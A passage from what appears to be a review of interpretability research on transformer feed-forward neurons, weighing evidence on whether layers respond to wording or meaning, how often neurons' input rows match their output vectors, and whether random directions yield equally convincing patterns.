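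A model can still recognize "social security" from neurons like these by combining several of them. Suppose one neuron responds to "social security" and "prime factors", and another to "social security" and "trade union". If both are active, only "social security" fits. Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three real neurons, and the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other sequences they observed. The scheme works well for word sequences because only one pair of words can end at any position, so the patterns that share a neuron never occur together.

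There is also indirect evidence that lower layers commonly pack many patterns into a few neurons. In an idealized model, this packing requires large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless its input closely matches a pattern. In the Pythia models, this combination was much more pronounced in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest.

These results conflict less with the OPT study than they may seem to. The idea that shallow patterns are few enough to have their own neurons is plausible for single tokens in a large model, because the vocabulary has only about 50,000 of them. It is much less plausible for combinations of tokens, because there are 2.5 billion possible pairs. Model size may also matter, since the jump in detected trigrams came at 30 billion parameters and the largest Pythia model in the 2023 study has 6.9 billion. And if only 0.2%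 of neurons are token detectors, many of the others could be polysemantic.

Both studies therefore support the claim that lower layers respond to wording.

Lower layers also assemble words from fragments. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that a model normally treats as one token, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and copied internal vectors from one run of the model to another. In Llama 2 7B, attention in the second block passed on information about the first fragment, and the feed-forward layer combined it with information about the last. Busigin and Pinter then multiplied the feed-forward layer's output by factors between 0 and 4. The result changed smoothly, with no threshold, and they argue that this rules out the retrieval of discrete entries from a key-value memory. This is weak evidence against the 2021 account, in which activations are continuous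 and each layer adds up hundreds of output vectors, because scaling such a sum would have a smooth effect whatever the rows detect.

### Whether upper-layer neurons respond to meaning

Neither the experts' labels nor the word-removal test rules out that an upper-layer row responds to a few topical words earlier in the sentence. A more direct test would change the meaning while keeping the wording fixed, or the reverse.

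In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues described a neuron in Pythia 1B that responds to the keyword "return" in Go code, but not in other programming languages that use the same keyword. The token is identical, so the surrounding text must make the difference. Other neurons responded to French text or to patent documents. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the model's prediction error on French text by an average of 8%, with little effect on other text. In the largest model, the corresponding rise was only 0.2%.

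These neurons clearly use context, but they may be responding to wording spread over a whole passage, since a programming language or a natural language is easy to recognize from its characteristic vocabulary. The French neuron also responded to French names in text written in other languages. Such neurons were most common in the middle layers, whereas the 2021 study still found mostly semantic patterns in the top layers.

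*GPT and Prejudice* (2025) counted neurons selective for particular concepts in a small eight-layer model, and found 4 in the first layer, 147 in the seventh and 142 in the eighth. These neurons were weak detectors. Their average precision was about 0.23 in most layers, where a perfect detector would score 1, and neurons in the upper layers were less specific to one concept. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) found that neurons selective for personality traits in Llama 3 were concentrated around layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19, although neurons for agreeableness were already common in the earliest layers. Counts like these don't separate meaning from wording, because a neuron can be selective for a concept just by responding to the words that usually express it.

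Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, did separate them. They chose 407 words with two clearly different senses, such as "bank", from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They then compared the activations of all the neurons in a layer for four kinds of sentence pair: same word and same meaning, same word and different meaning, different words and same meaning, and different words and different meanings. From the average similarity of each kind, they calculated

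R = (same word, different meaning − different words, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different words, different meanings)

A positive R means sharing a word makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does, and R = 1 means the word form accounts for all the similarity. In the largest model tested, Llama 2 70B, the two averages in the numerator were 0.117 and 0.076, and R was 0.45.

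R was positive in every layer of all nine models. It was highest in the first layer, as the 2021 result would suggest, but after that it did not fall steadily:

| Model | First layer | A quarter of the way up | Halfway | Three-quarters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
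| Llama 2 13B | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Much of the fall happens in the first quarter of the model, well before the point where the 2021 labels switched. In Llama 2 13B, the influence of wording then recovers, and in ELECTRA it is stronger in the last layer than a quarter of the way up. These figures may understate the role of meaning in upper layers, because Ait Hou and Hwa measured activations at the word itself, where the residual stream still includes that word's embedding. A neuron that responds to a topic might be more active later in the sentence.

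The comparison provides direct evidence that neurons respond to meaning, because pairs with different words and the same meaning had more similar activations than pairs that shared neither. Part of that similarity could come from grammar or subject matter, since synonyms tend to appear in similar sentences. The comparison also describes whole layers, and the results for individual neurons look different. Ait Hou and Hwa called a neuron sense-selective if its average activations for the two senses of a word differed by more than two standard deviations. In GPT-2, 0.88% of neurons met this threshold in the first layer and 0.72% in the last, so sense-selective neurons did not become more common with depth.

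Some of these neurons probably don't distinguish senses. The highest share, 1.8%, was in the first layer of Pythia 1B. That layer receives only the current token, so its neurons cannot use context to tell one sense of "bank" from another. They might respond to a difference in form, such as "bank" versus "banks", that happened to correlate with the sense in these sentences. Chance could also contribute, because some senses had only five example sentences. With five sentences, random variation alone would put about 1.3% of neurons over the threshold, although with ten, which is close to the average, it would put only about 0.03% over. An intervention suggests that at least some of the neurons do distinguish senses. GPT-2 favoured words that fit the right sense 73% of the time, and this fell by 8 percentage points when the researchers replaced the activations of sense-selective neurons with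 their averages. Doing the same to neurons that were not sense-selective lowered it by less than one point.

Information about wording also remains available to rows in the upper layers. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, studied the residual stream of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and other models. They tested whether a sentence's vector was closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. At every depth, the sentence with similar words was sometimes closer, though less often in the upper layers. They also trained simple classifiers to identify the current token from its vector. The classifiers did best in the first layers and worst around the middle, then improved before declining again near the end. Performance on several standard tests of meaning also dipped in the middle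 layers, so the loss of token information there was not matched by a gain in information about meaning.

Evidence from models of several designs gives good support to the claim that lower layers respond mostly to wording. Support for the claim that upper layers respond to meaning is weaker. For individual rows, the evidence is still largely experts' impressions of a shared topic and the absence of shared wording. Direct comparisons show that meaning affects the activations of a layer as a whole, but they have not shown that more neurons respond to a meaning regardless of wording in higher layers than in lower ones.

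## How often a row and its output vector agree

Most of the evidence so far concerns the text that activates a neuron, but the neuron's output vector provides a separate check. If, as Geva and colleagues conjectured, each output vector favours the tokens that tend to follow its row's pattern, then a row that responds to "owing in large" should have an output vector that favours "part". A computer can test this for every neuron in a model without anyone having to describe a pattern or decide whether it is shallow or semantic.

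### Reading an output vector as a ranking of tokens

The test relies on vocabulary projection. Geva and colleagues multiplied each output vector v by the output embedding matrix E, which has one vector per token, just as the model does with the residual stream after its last layer. They then applied softmax:

p = softmax(v·E)

This gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. Suppose v = (1, 2) and the vocabulary contains only "part", "line" and "the", with embeddings (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−1, 0). The dot products are 3, 2 and −1, and softmax converts them into probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the top token is "part".

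The model multiplies v by the neuron's activation and adds the result to everything else in the residual stream, so it never makes this prediction itself. In the example, an activation of 2 would raise the probability of "part" to 0.88. The order of the tokens stays the same for any positive activation, so Geva and colleagues relied mainly on the order. In gated models, a negative activation reverses the order, so the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list.

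Vocabulary projection also assumes that all layers represent tokens in the same way as the last one, which Geva and colleagues called naive. An output vector from layer 3 of their model enters a residual stream that 13 more blocks will read and add to, and those blocks may use it in ways that have little to do with E. The assumption has some support even in the bottom few layers, where the top token from projecting the residual stream itself already matched the model's final prediction for roughly a third of prefixes. More recent studies choose their layers with this problem in mind. Avrahamy and colleagues analysed layers 18 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B because the residual stream there is most closely aligned with the output embeddings. They included an early layer only for Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings.

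### Matches in the upper layers

For each neuron, Geva and colleagues found the training prefix that most activated its row, then checked whether the token that followed the prefix was also the top token of the neuron's output vector. The agreement rate is the share of neurons in a layer for which the two tokens match.

For neuron 881 of layer 15, for example, the top token of the output vector is "part". One of the neuron's trigger prefixes is "Comet served only briefly with the fleet, owing in large", and the next word in the article is "part". Geva and colleagues checked the 50 prefixes that activated this row most, and "part" followed 46 of them. The row and its output vector would therefore agree if almost any of the 50 had ranked first.

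The agreement rate between rows and their output vectors was close to zero in layers 1 to 10, then rose quickly from layer 11 to a maximum of 3.5%. Geva and colleagues compared this with the 0.0004% expected from picking a token at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000. They also found that the next token tended to rank higher in the output vector's full ranking in the upper layers, so some neurons that fail the test may still favour the right token to some extent.

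Neurons were more likely to pass if their output vector gave its top token a high probability. Of the 100 neurons with the highest such probabilities, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, where an even spread would have put about 38. Part of this may reflect the length of the vectors, since doubling a vector makes its probabilities more extreme without changing the order of the tokens. For 46 of the 100, the top token followed at least one of the row's 50 strongest prefixes. The paper gives six examples:

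| Neuron | Top token of the output vector | Share of the 50 prefixes it follows | End of one such prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, 881 | part | 92% | owing in large |
| Layer 16, 2070 | line | 84% | with one ship of the |
| Layer 15, 222 | each | 68% | when bees and wasps resemble |
| Layer 16, 752 | played | 16% | girlfriend of a depressed man |
| Layer 13, 2601 | extratropical | 4% | large scale storms such as |
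| Layer 12, 3186 | jail | 4% | sentenced to twenty days in |

A share of 4% is two prefixes out of 50, which is still very unlikely to be a coincidence for a rare word. If one token in 100,000 is "extratropical", the chance that it follows at least two of 50 random prefixes is about one in 8 million. But a single match means little for a very common word, because a word that makes up 5% of all text would follow at least one of 50 random prefixes 92% of the time. The strength of the evidence from the 46 neurons therefore depends on their top tokens, and the paper gives only six of them. For the other 54 neurons, the top token followed none of the 50 prefixes, although their output vectors were among the most confident in the model.

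### What chance would produce

An agreement rate of 3.5% is about 9,000 times the rate expected from choosing tokens at random. This baseline is weak because it assumes that output vectors are equally likely to favour any token. For a given token, let q be the share of a layer's output vectors that have it at the top, and p the share of strongest prefixes that it follows. If rows and output vectors were unrelated, the expected agreement rate would be the sum of p × q over all tokens. When q is the same for every token, this sum is 1 divided by the vocabulary size, however common some tokens are in the text. When output vectors tend to favour common tokens, the sum can be far larger.

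A few words are very common. By Zipf's law, which *Modeling the Unigram Distribution* (2021) summarizes, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. *TIDE* (2026) counts the tokens in WikiText-103, the corpus used in 2021, with Llama 3's tokenizer. The rarest tenth of tokens occur once or twice each, while the most common tenth occur at least 1,856 times each.

If Zipf's law held exactly for a vocabulary of 267,744 tokens, the most common token would make up 7.6% of the text, the second 3.8% and the third 2.5%. Suppose the next tokens after the strongest prefixes had these frequencies, and so did the top tokens of the output vectors. The chance of a match would be 0.076² + 0.038² + 0.025² and so on, which adds up to about 0.96%. Other assumptions about the output vectors give very different results:

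| Top tokens of the output vectors | Agreement by chance | 3.5% as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the vocabulary | 0.0004% | about 9,000 |
| One in ten follows word frequency, the rest spread evenly | 0.1% | 36 |
| All follow word frequency | 0.96% | 3.6 |
| All are the most common token | 7.6% | 0.5 |

The scenario in the table's last row is unrealistic, but it shows that a layer could exceed a 3.5% match rate without any relationship between its rows and its output vectors. Even if all top tokens followed word frequency, chance would produce only about 39 matches among a layer's 4,096 neurons. The best layer had about 143, so random variation can't explain the difference.

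It is hard to say which assumption comes closest. Top tokens in the lower layers can't follow word frequency, because the agreement rate there is near zero and would otherwise be near 1%. In the upper layers, some output vectors seem to favour very common words. Geva and colleagues looked at prefixes for which a layer's top token was also the top token of at least one of its neurons, and in 60% of these cases the target token was a common word such as "the" or "of". But a few neurons could account for most of those cases, because the same neuron can be active on many prefixes. The six published examples suggest a mixture, since "part" and "each" are fairly common and "extratropical" is rare.

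Geva and colleagues reported only a comparison with a random token. A better baseline would be to shuffle the output vectors within each layer, so that each row is paired with another neuron's vector, and count the matches again. The shuffled pairs would contain the same next tokens and top tokens as the real ones, so any difference in the agreement rate would have to come from the pairing.

### A strict test that most neurons fail

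Even in the layer with the highest agreement rate, 96.5% of neurons fail the test. This is evidence against the literal conjecture that the output vector represents the distribution of tokens that follow the pattern, but it is weaker evidence against a looser version, because the test is very strict.

The test checks each neuron on only one prefix and requires an exact match with the next word, so a reasonable prediction can easily fail. Row 895, for example, responds to "press". If its output vector favoured "conference" and its strongest prefix were "She decides not to press", the neuron would fail, even though "conference" is an excellent guess after several of its other prefixes. Many prefixes also have no single correct continuation. The perplexity of 18.7 means that the whole model gives the actual next word a probability of about 5% on (geometric) average, and there is little reason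 to expect a single neuron to do much better.

A neuron can help predict the next word even when that word is not the top token of its output vector. Geva and colleagues found that in every layer, for at least 68% of prefixes, the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its 4,096 neurons. The layer's prediction came from adding up many output vectors. For example, if one vector promotes verbs and another promotes legal words, their sum might promote "sue" more strongly than either does alone.

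### Groups of related tokens

In their 2022 annotation study, Geva and colleagues examined the top 30 tokens of each output vector instead of just the first. The study covered ten vectors per layer from the 2021 model and ten per layer from a 12-layer version of GPT-2. In the 2021 model, annotators could assign 55.1% of the tokens to a pattern, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. The figures for GPT-2 were 37% and 16%.

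The real and random vectors also produced different kinds of patterns. In the 2021 model, the random vectors produced only groups of names, which make up a large part of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, semantic patterns covered 24.9% of the tokens for real vectors but only 4% for random ones. One output vector favoured pronouns such as "Her", "She" and "Their", another favoured adverbs such as "largely" and "rapidly", and a third favoured words for food and drink, including "coffee", "burgers" and "sushi".

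These groups appeared in every layer, including those where the agreement rate was close to zero. In 2021, the researchers had suggested that lower layers might not share the output embedding space, which would make projecting their output vectors meaningless. That explanation for the low agreement rate is less convincing after the 2022 results, because many lower-layer vectors have a readable meaning, even though it isn't the next word. Geva and colleagues concluded that output vectors represent general concepts rather than particular tokens. They did not compare these concepts with the prefixes that activate the matching rows, so we can't tell from their study how often the two agree.

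They did show that the projection can predict what a neuron does. They found ten output vectors in GPT-2 that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at a fairly high value while the model continued prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and its perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

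A vector's top tokens may show only part of what it contains. Avrahamy and colleagues treat each weight vector as a mixture and search for nearby directions, which they call vocabulary channels, in which a few tokens stand out sharply from the rest. For each channel of a gate row, a language model wrote a description, then sentences that matched it and sentences that didn't. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others for 71% of channels, compared with 25% for a random baseline. In layer 4 of Gemma 2, the figures were 46% and 17%. A simpler method, which repeatedly read off the top tokens of the original vector and masked them, did no better than chance in Gemma 2. If output vectors are similar mixtures, a neuron could promote the right next word as part of one concept while a token from another concept ranks first.

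### Comparing the weights directly

Gerstner and Schütze compared rows and output vectors without using the vocabulary. Both belong to the same residual stream at nearly the same depth, because a row reads the stream just before the layer adds the output vector to it. The researchers measured the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In all 12 gated models, the median cosine between the linear row and the output vector is positive at first and negative in the last layers, reflecting a switch from reinforcing the input to opposing it.

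A neuron counted as writing to a direction it detects if its output vector had a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 with either of its two input rows. In Llama 3.2 3B, 25% of all neurons met this condition, and up to 50% did in layers 7 to 11. Chance is much less of a concern here than with the agreement rate, because two random vectors with about 3,000 entries, the size used in this model, typically have a cosine of about 0.02 or −0.02.

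More than 80% of these neurons were of one type, which Gerstner and Schütze call conditional enrichment. The output vector is similar to the linear row and roughly perpendicular to the gate row, so when the gate is open, the neuron strengthens whatever the linear row detects. This can help explain how rows and output vectors in a lower layer might be closely related and still have an agreement rate near zero. If the residual stream there mainly represents the current word, a neuron that strengthens what it detects will favour that word or related ones, and the next word is usually neither. However, the two results come from different models, and the 2021 model has no gates.

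Input and output vectors with a high cosine can still differ. Cosines close to 1 were rare, and Gerstner and Schütze suggest that many neurons add something new but related, as a neuron would if it detected "Ireland" and wrote "Dublin". Vectors with a low cosine can also have related meanings. Suppose the gate row is (1, 0), the linear row is (0, 1) and the direction for the word "well" is (1, 1). The rows are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with "well". A strong positive activation requires both dot products to be positive, so the neuron tests for the same word in two ways and makes fewer mistakes than it would with one row. Gerstner and Schütze found several neurons that seem to do this.

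Their case studies also show that a row can respond to the model's guess about the next word rather than to the text itself. One neuron in OLMo 7B reads and writes the direction for "review". It activates most strongly where a review is likely to begin, such as the line break after the description of an e-book. By this point the residual stream already contains the guess that "review" comes next, and the neuron reinforces it. Someone who read only the trigger prefixes would see book descriptions and might label the neuron "e-books". Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all of them in the last few layers, so these neurons may be unusual.

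### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

Cosines and matching tokens don't measure whether a person would describe a neuron's input and output the same way. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write descriptions from different kinds of evidence, then tested each description against both the neuron's input and its output. They sampled 80 neurons from each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

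In the input test, a second language model wrote five sentences that fit the description and five unrelated ones. The description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the neuron while Llama continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two other neurons. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description. A description unrelated to the neuron would pass the input test about half the time and the output test a third of the time.

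| Evidence behind the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that most activate the neuron | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| The same, with the best of several descriptions chosen | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Vocabulary projection of the output vector | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Tokens whose scores change most when the neuron is amplified | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| Strongest sentences, projection and score changes together | 86.2% | 41.8% |

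The 71.2% figure is the most informative about how rows relate to output vectors. These descriptions used no activating text, yet they often predicted which sentences would activate the neuron. If each description were either always right or no better than a coin toss, about 42% would be always right. That suggests a much more widespread connection than the 3.5% agreement rate does, although it concerns a newer model and the input test is easy. The other five sentences are deliberately off-topic, and any difference in average activation is enough to pass. A neuron that suppresses the word it detects could also pass, because the projection included the 50 lowest-ranked tokens as well as the 50 highest.

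In the other direction, the connection is hard to see. Descriptions based on activating sentences scored 36.9% on the output test, barely above guessing. By the same reasoning as before, only about 5% of them would have identified the right texts without guessing. This may be partly because the test is insensitive. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it fairly noisy, and even descriptions based on the output vector scored only 45.8%. Amplifying a single neuron may not affect the text recognizably, because one neuron makes only a small change to the residual stream.

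The researchers also compared descriptions by hand for 100 sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B. For 41% of features, they judged the description from activating inputs to be similar to the one from vocabulary projection. For 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, such as birdwatching for a feature that activated on bird species. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relationship. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for neurons. The comparison also included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so it left out features for which either description was plainly wrong.

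Output vectors also helped to find inputs that activate features that had seemed dead. For 1,850 such features in Gemma 2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the features trained on the residual stream but only 9.1% of those trained on feed-forward layers. With about 1,600 prompts per feature, some of these activations could be due to chance. Testing prompts made from random tokens would have shown how many.

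### Detecting one thing and writing another

A mismatch between a row and its output vector is not evidence that the row fails to detect a pattern. Shuffling the output vectors among the neurons of the last layer would reduce the agreement rate to chance and worsen the model's predictions. But each row would still respond to exactly the same prefixes, because its activation doesn't depend on any output vector in its own layer.

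Trained models can also benefit from pairing inputs and outputs with different meanings. The blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes an autoencoder feature that activates most on words such as "Election", "Inauguration" and "funeral", and promotes "day", "week" and "year", producing phrases like "election year". In OLMo 7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron that promotes "these" when the residual stream points towards "today" or "nowadays", presumably because "these days" would fit. The token detectors in OPT mostly suppress the word that activates them, so they would fail a test that looks for that word at the top of the ranking. In lower layers, a neuron that helps to assemble "poor" from two fragments has to pass on information about "poor" itself, and later layers can predict the next word.

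Agreement does not prove that a row detects something a person could describe. During training, each prefix that activates a neuron changes the neuron's output vector in proportion to the activation. In the last layer, the change is roughly towards the embedding of the token that came next and away from the tokens the model had predicted. An output vector can therefore come to favour the words that followed its row's strongest prefixes even if those prefixes have little else in common. This explains neuron 881 less well, because 46 of its 50 strongest prefixes continue with the same word, which would be very unlikely in a random collection of prefixes.

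## Whether random directions and other corpora give patterns too

If 100 million prefixes are ranked by the dot product of their vectors with almost any direction, the top 25 might resemble one another. Similar texts tend to have similar vectors, and similar vectors have similar dot products with any direction. Suppose all vectors have the same length and two of them have a cosine of 0.9. If one only just makes the top 25 along a random direction, the other has about a 12% chance of making it too, compared with one in 4 million for an unrelated prefix. A few clusters of similar prefixes can therefore fill the whole list, and an expert may find a pattern in it even if the model doesn't use the direction.

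### Neurons and random directions in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared neurons with random directions in BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next word. They used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the last layer's vector at a special token that marks the start of the input. Researchers often use this vector to represent the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues called each of the vector's 768 entries a neuron.

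Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, each set taken from a single corpus. Some sets contained the sentences that ranked highest by the value of a randomly chosen neuron or by the dot product with a random vector. Others contained sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random. Any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences counted as a pattern, including sentence length.

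| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.1 |

Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, and the patterns covered just as many sentences. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the BERT paper gives no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the true rate for neurons could be roughly 20 percentage points above or below the rate for random directions. The gap between either rate and the rate for random sentences is much too large to be a coincidence. Ranking sentences along a direction brings similar ones together whether or not the direction is a neuron.

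Based on the last row of the table, an annotator working alone would have reported a pattern in about a third of the random sets (14% plus half of 38%). This also matters for the 2021 study, in which only one expert read each row's prefixes.

### Different patterns in different corpora

The top sentences for one BERT neuron, number 221, had a clear pattern in each of three corpora, but it was never the same pattern:

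| Corpus | What the top sentences share | Part of one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | They ask what a song means | "What's the meaning of Johnny Cash's song" |
| Wikipedia passages | They begin with a date | "On 15 September 1940, known as the Battle of Britain Day" |
| Novels | Someone takes out an object | "Pilcher took a walkie-talkie out of his coat" |

Someone who had looked only at the Quora corpus might have called neuron 221 a neuron for song meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues found nothing unusual about this neuron, and they counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. That average may come from as few as eight neurons, because the 25 neuron sets in the table are spread over all four corpora and no corpus has more than eight.

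Merging the corpora might not have revealed the other patterns. The researchers compared the ranges of each neuron's ten highest activations between pairs of corpora, and they overlapped in 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other, so a merged top ten would have included sentences from only one of the two.

### Why a meaningless direction can have a pattern

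Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these patterns to narrow corpora, clusters of similar sentences and the annotators. A simple linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, using only the sentence's vector. Each corpus therefore occupies its own region of the vector space, and the corpus's most extreme sentences in any direction come from that region.

This explains why the patterns differ between corpora, but not why they exist. The researchers attribute them to clusters within each corpus. They measured how similar the top sentences were to one another and how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the corpus. To compare the histograms of these two measures, they divided the area the histograms share by the total area they cover. This score averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference supports the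 explanation, although both scores are low on a scale from 0 to 1.

The number of patterns found also depends partly on the annotator. The six annotators found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction.

Some neurons still have a stable relationship with a word across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences of each corpus into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group, which would happen 1.7% of the time if the groups were in random order. In any single corpus, it happened for 23% to 30% of all pairs of a neuron and a common word. For 1.6% of pairs, the frequency changed steadily in the same direction in all four corpora, compared with about 0.06% if the results in each corpus were independent. A list of ten sentences is a poor way to find these relationships. Random directions might have them too, since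 a random direction is a mixture of many neurons.

### Why feed-forward neurons might be different

*Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) reviews the BERT study and the 2021 row study together as research on feed-forward layers. However, the BERT neurons are entries of the vector that leaves the last layer, not hidden units inside a feed-forward layer. There is a theoretical reason to expect hidden units to be more meaningful than these entries.

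Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂, with nothing in between. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) shows that one can insert any rotation O and its inverse without changing the result:

W₂ O⁻¹ O W₁ x = W₂ W₁ x

The rotation changes what every intermediate entry responds to without changing the function the network computes. A single entry could therefore respond to anything, and we have no reason to expect it to be interpretable.

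A non-linearity that acts on each entry separately breaks this symmetry. If two hidden units have dot products of 3 and −1, ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. Rotating the pair (3, −1) by a quarter turn gives (1, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (3, −1). The second unit now contributes −1 instead of 0, so the rotated layer gives a different output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the axes singled out by such a non-linearity a privileged basis. This basis encourages features to align with individual neurons, but the paper warns that they often don't.

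The argument favours single neurons over random mixtures of neurons in the same layer, but not trained rows over random ones. A random vector placed in the first weight matrix would also get its own ReLU, so its strongest inputs could be as similar to one another as those of a trained row.

### Experiments on newer models

Results for the residual stream, where the argument gives no reason to expect special axes, mostly agree with the BERT study. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had a language model describe each direction from the texts that activated it most, then predict its activation on other texts. By this measure, entries of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions.

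De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) did find a difference with a more sensitive test in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They took pairs of models, matched each residual-stream entry in one model to the most strongly correlated entry in the other, and measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27, and fell to 0.25 when they randomly rotated one of the models. It dropped in all 12 pairs. The original axes therefore matched slightly better than randomly rotated ones, but an optimized rotation did far better than the original axes. The BERT study could not have detected an effect this small with 25 sets.

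There is less evidence about neurons inside feed-forward layers. The blog post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports scores for feed-forward neurons and for random directions in the same layer. Learned sparse features beat both, but that doesn't establish whether neurons beat random directions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) provides indirect support for neurons. It traced which internal units produce a given behaviour and found that feed-forward neurons performed as well as sparse-autoencoder features, with equally few units. This would be surprising if the model spread every feature evenly over a whole layer. But the result doesn't show that a neuron's top texts have more in common than a random direction's.

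Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) came close to testing random rows in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave a sparse autoencoder random input vectors and kept these fixed, so training changed only the activation thresholds and the output side. The autoencoder took the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B as input and had 73,728 features, about 160 of which were active at a time. For each of 200 features, a language model wrote a description based on up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly, then used the description to judge which of 100 other texts activated the feature.

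Roughly 30% of the features with random input vectors scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5, so a substantial minority had a description that worked fairly well on new texts. Training still made a large difference, as the average for a fully trained autoencoder was 0.90. The paper's best-known comparison, 0.87 against 0.90, uses a different baseline with trained input vectors, so it has little bearing on random rows. No such difference between random and trained vectors appeared in BERT, where annotators only had to find a pattern in the top ten. The models and methods differ, but it makes sense that predicting activations on new texts is a harder test for a meaningless direction to pass.

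### Transformers with random weights

As another control, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the weights of whole Pythia models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the randomization kept the mean and variance of each weight matrix. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of the random and the original models. A language model then described 100 features per autoencoder and used each description to judge which tokens activated the feature.

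In many settings, features from models with random weights scored about as well as features from trained models, although the gap was wider in the smaller models. A model with random weights cannot have learned anything about language, so the patterns must come from the text. It still gives a token the same embedding each time the token appears, and later layers preserve some of the similarity between those occurrences. When each occurrence got a new random vector instead, the scores fell to near chance.

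In random models, a feature's strongest activations tended to fall on one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in trained models they became less concentrated on particular tokens in higher layers. The scores did not reflect this difference because a description such as "the word 'press'" is easy to write and check.

### What a control might have shown in 2021

The 2021 row study by Geva and colleagues had no random-direction control, and random directions might well have matched its main result. On the two Wikipedia collections, both annotators in the BERT study found a pattern in all 14 neuron sets and in 15 of the 17 random-direction sets. Geva and colleagues also used Wikipedia text and found a pattern in every row, with an easier threshold of three prefixes in 25. They also selected more extreme examples: one prefix in 4 million, compared with about one sentence in 20,000 for the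 top ten in the larger BERT corpora.

In the lowest layers, a random vector could easily produce shallow patterns. The residual stream there still consists largely of the current word's embedding, so prefixes that end in the same word have similar vectors. The prefixes that best match a random vector would probably end in the few words whose embeddings match it best. The layer 1 row whose top prefixes end in "substitutes" may be no more specialized than a random vector.

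The shift towards semantic patterns is harder to attribute to the text alone, because features in the random Pythia models stayed tied to particular tokens at every depth. But the shift could come from the residual stream rather than from the rows. If a trained model's upper layers give similar vectors to prefixes on the same topic, the prefixes that rank highest for a random vector would tend to share a topic too. Ranking the 2021 prefixes by random vectors at each layer would distinguish between the two explanations.

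This objection is much weaker against a match between a row and its own output vector. A random direction might collect prefixes that continue with "part", as the row of neuron 881 does, but a randomly chosen output vector would be very unlikely to favour the same word. The same goes for the OPT token detectors, whose output vectors mostly oppose the tokens they detect.

The 2021 study's use of a single corpus was a smaller problem than its missing control, because the model had trained only on that corpus. Labels such as "TV shows" still describe only how a row behaves on Wikipedia. Newer models also train on code, conversations and web pages, so a description based on one corpus could miss most of what a neuron does.

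### Mixed corpora and next-token neurons

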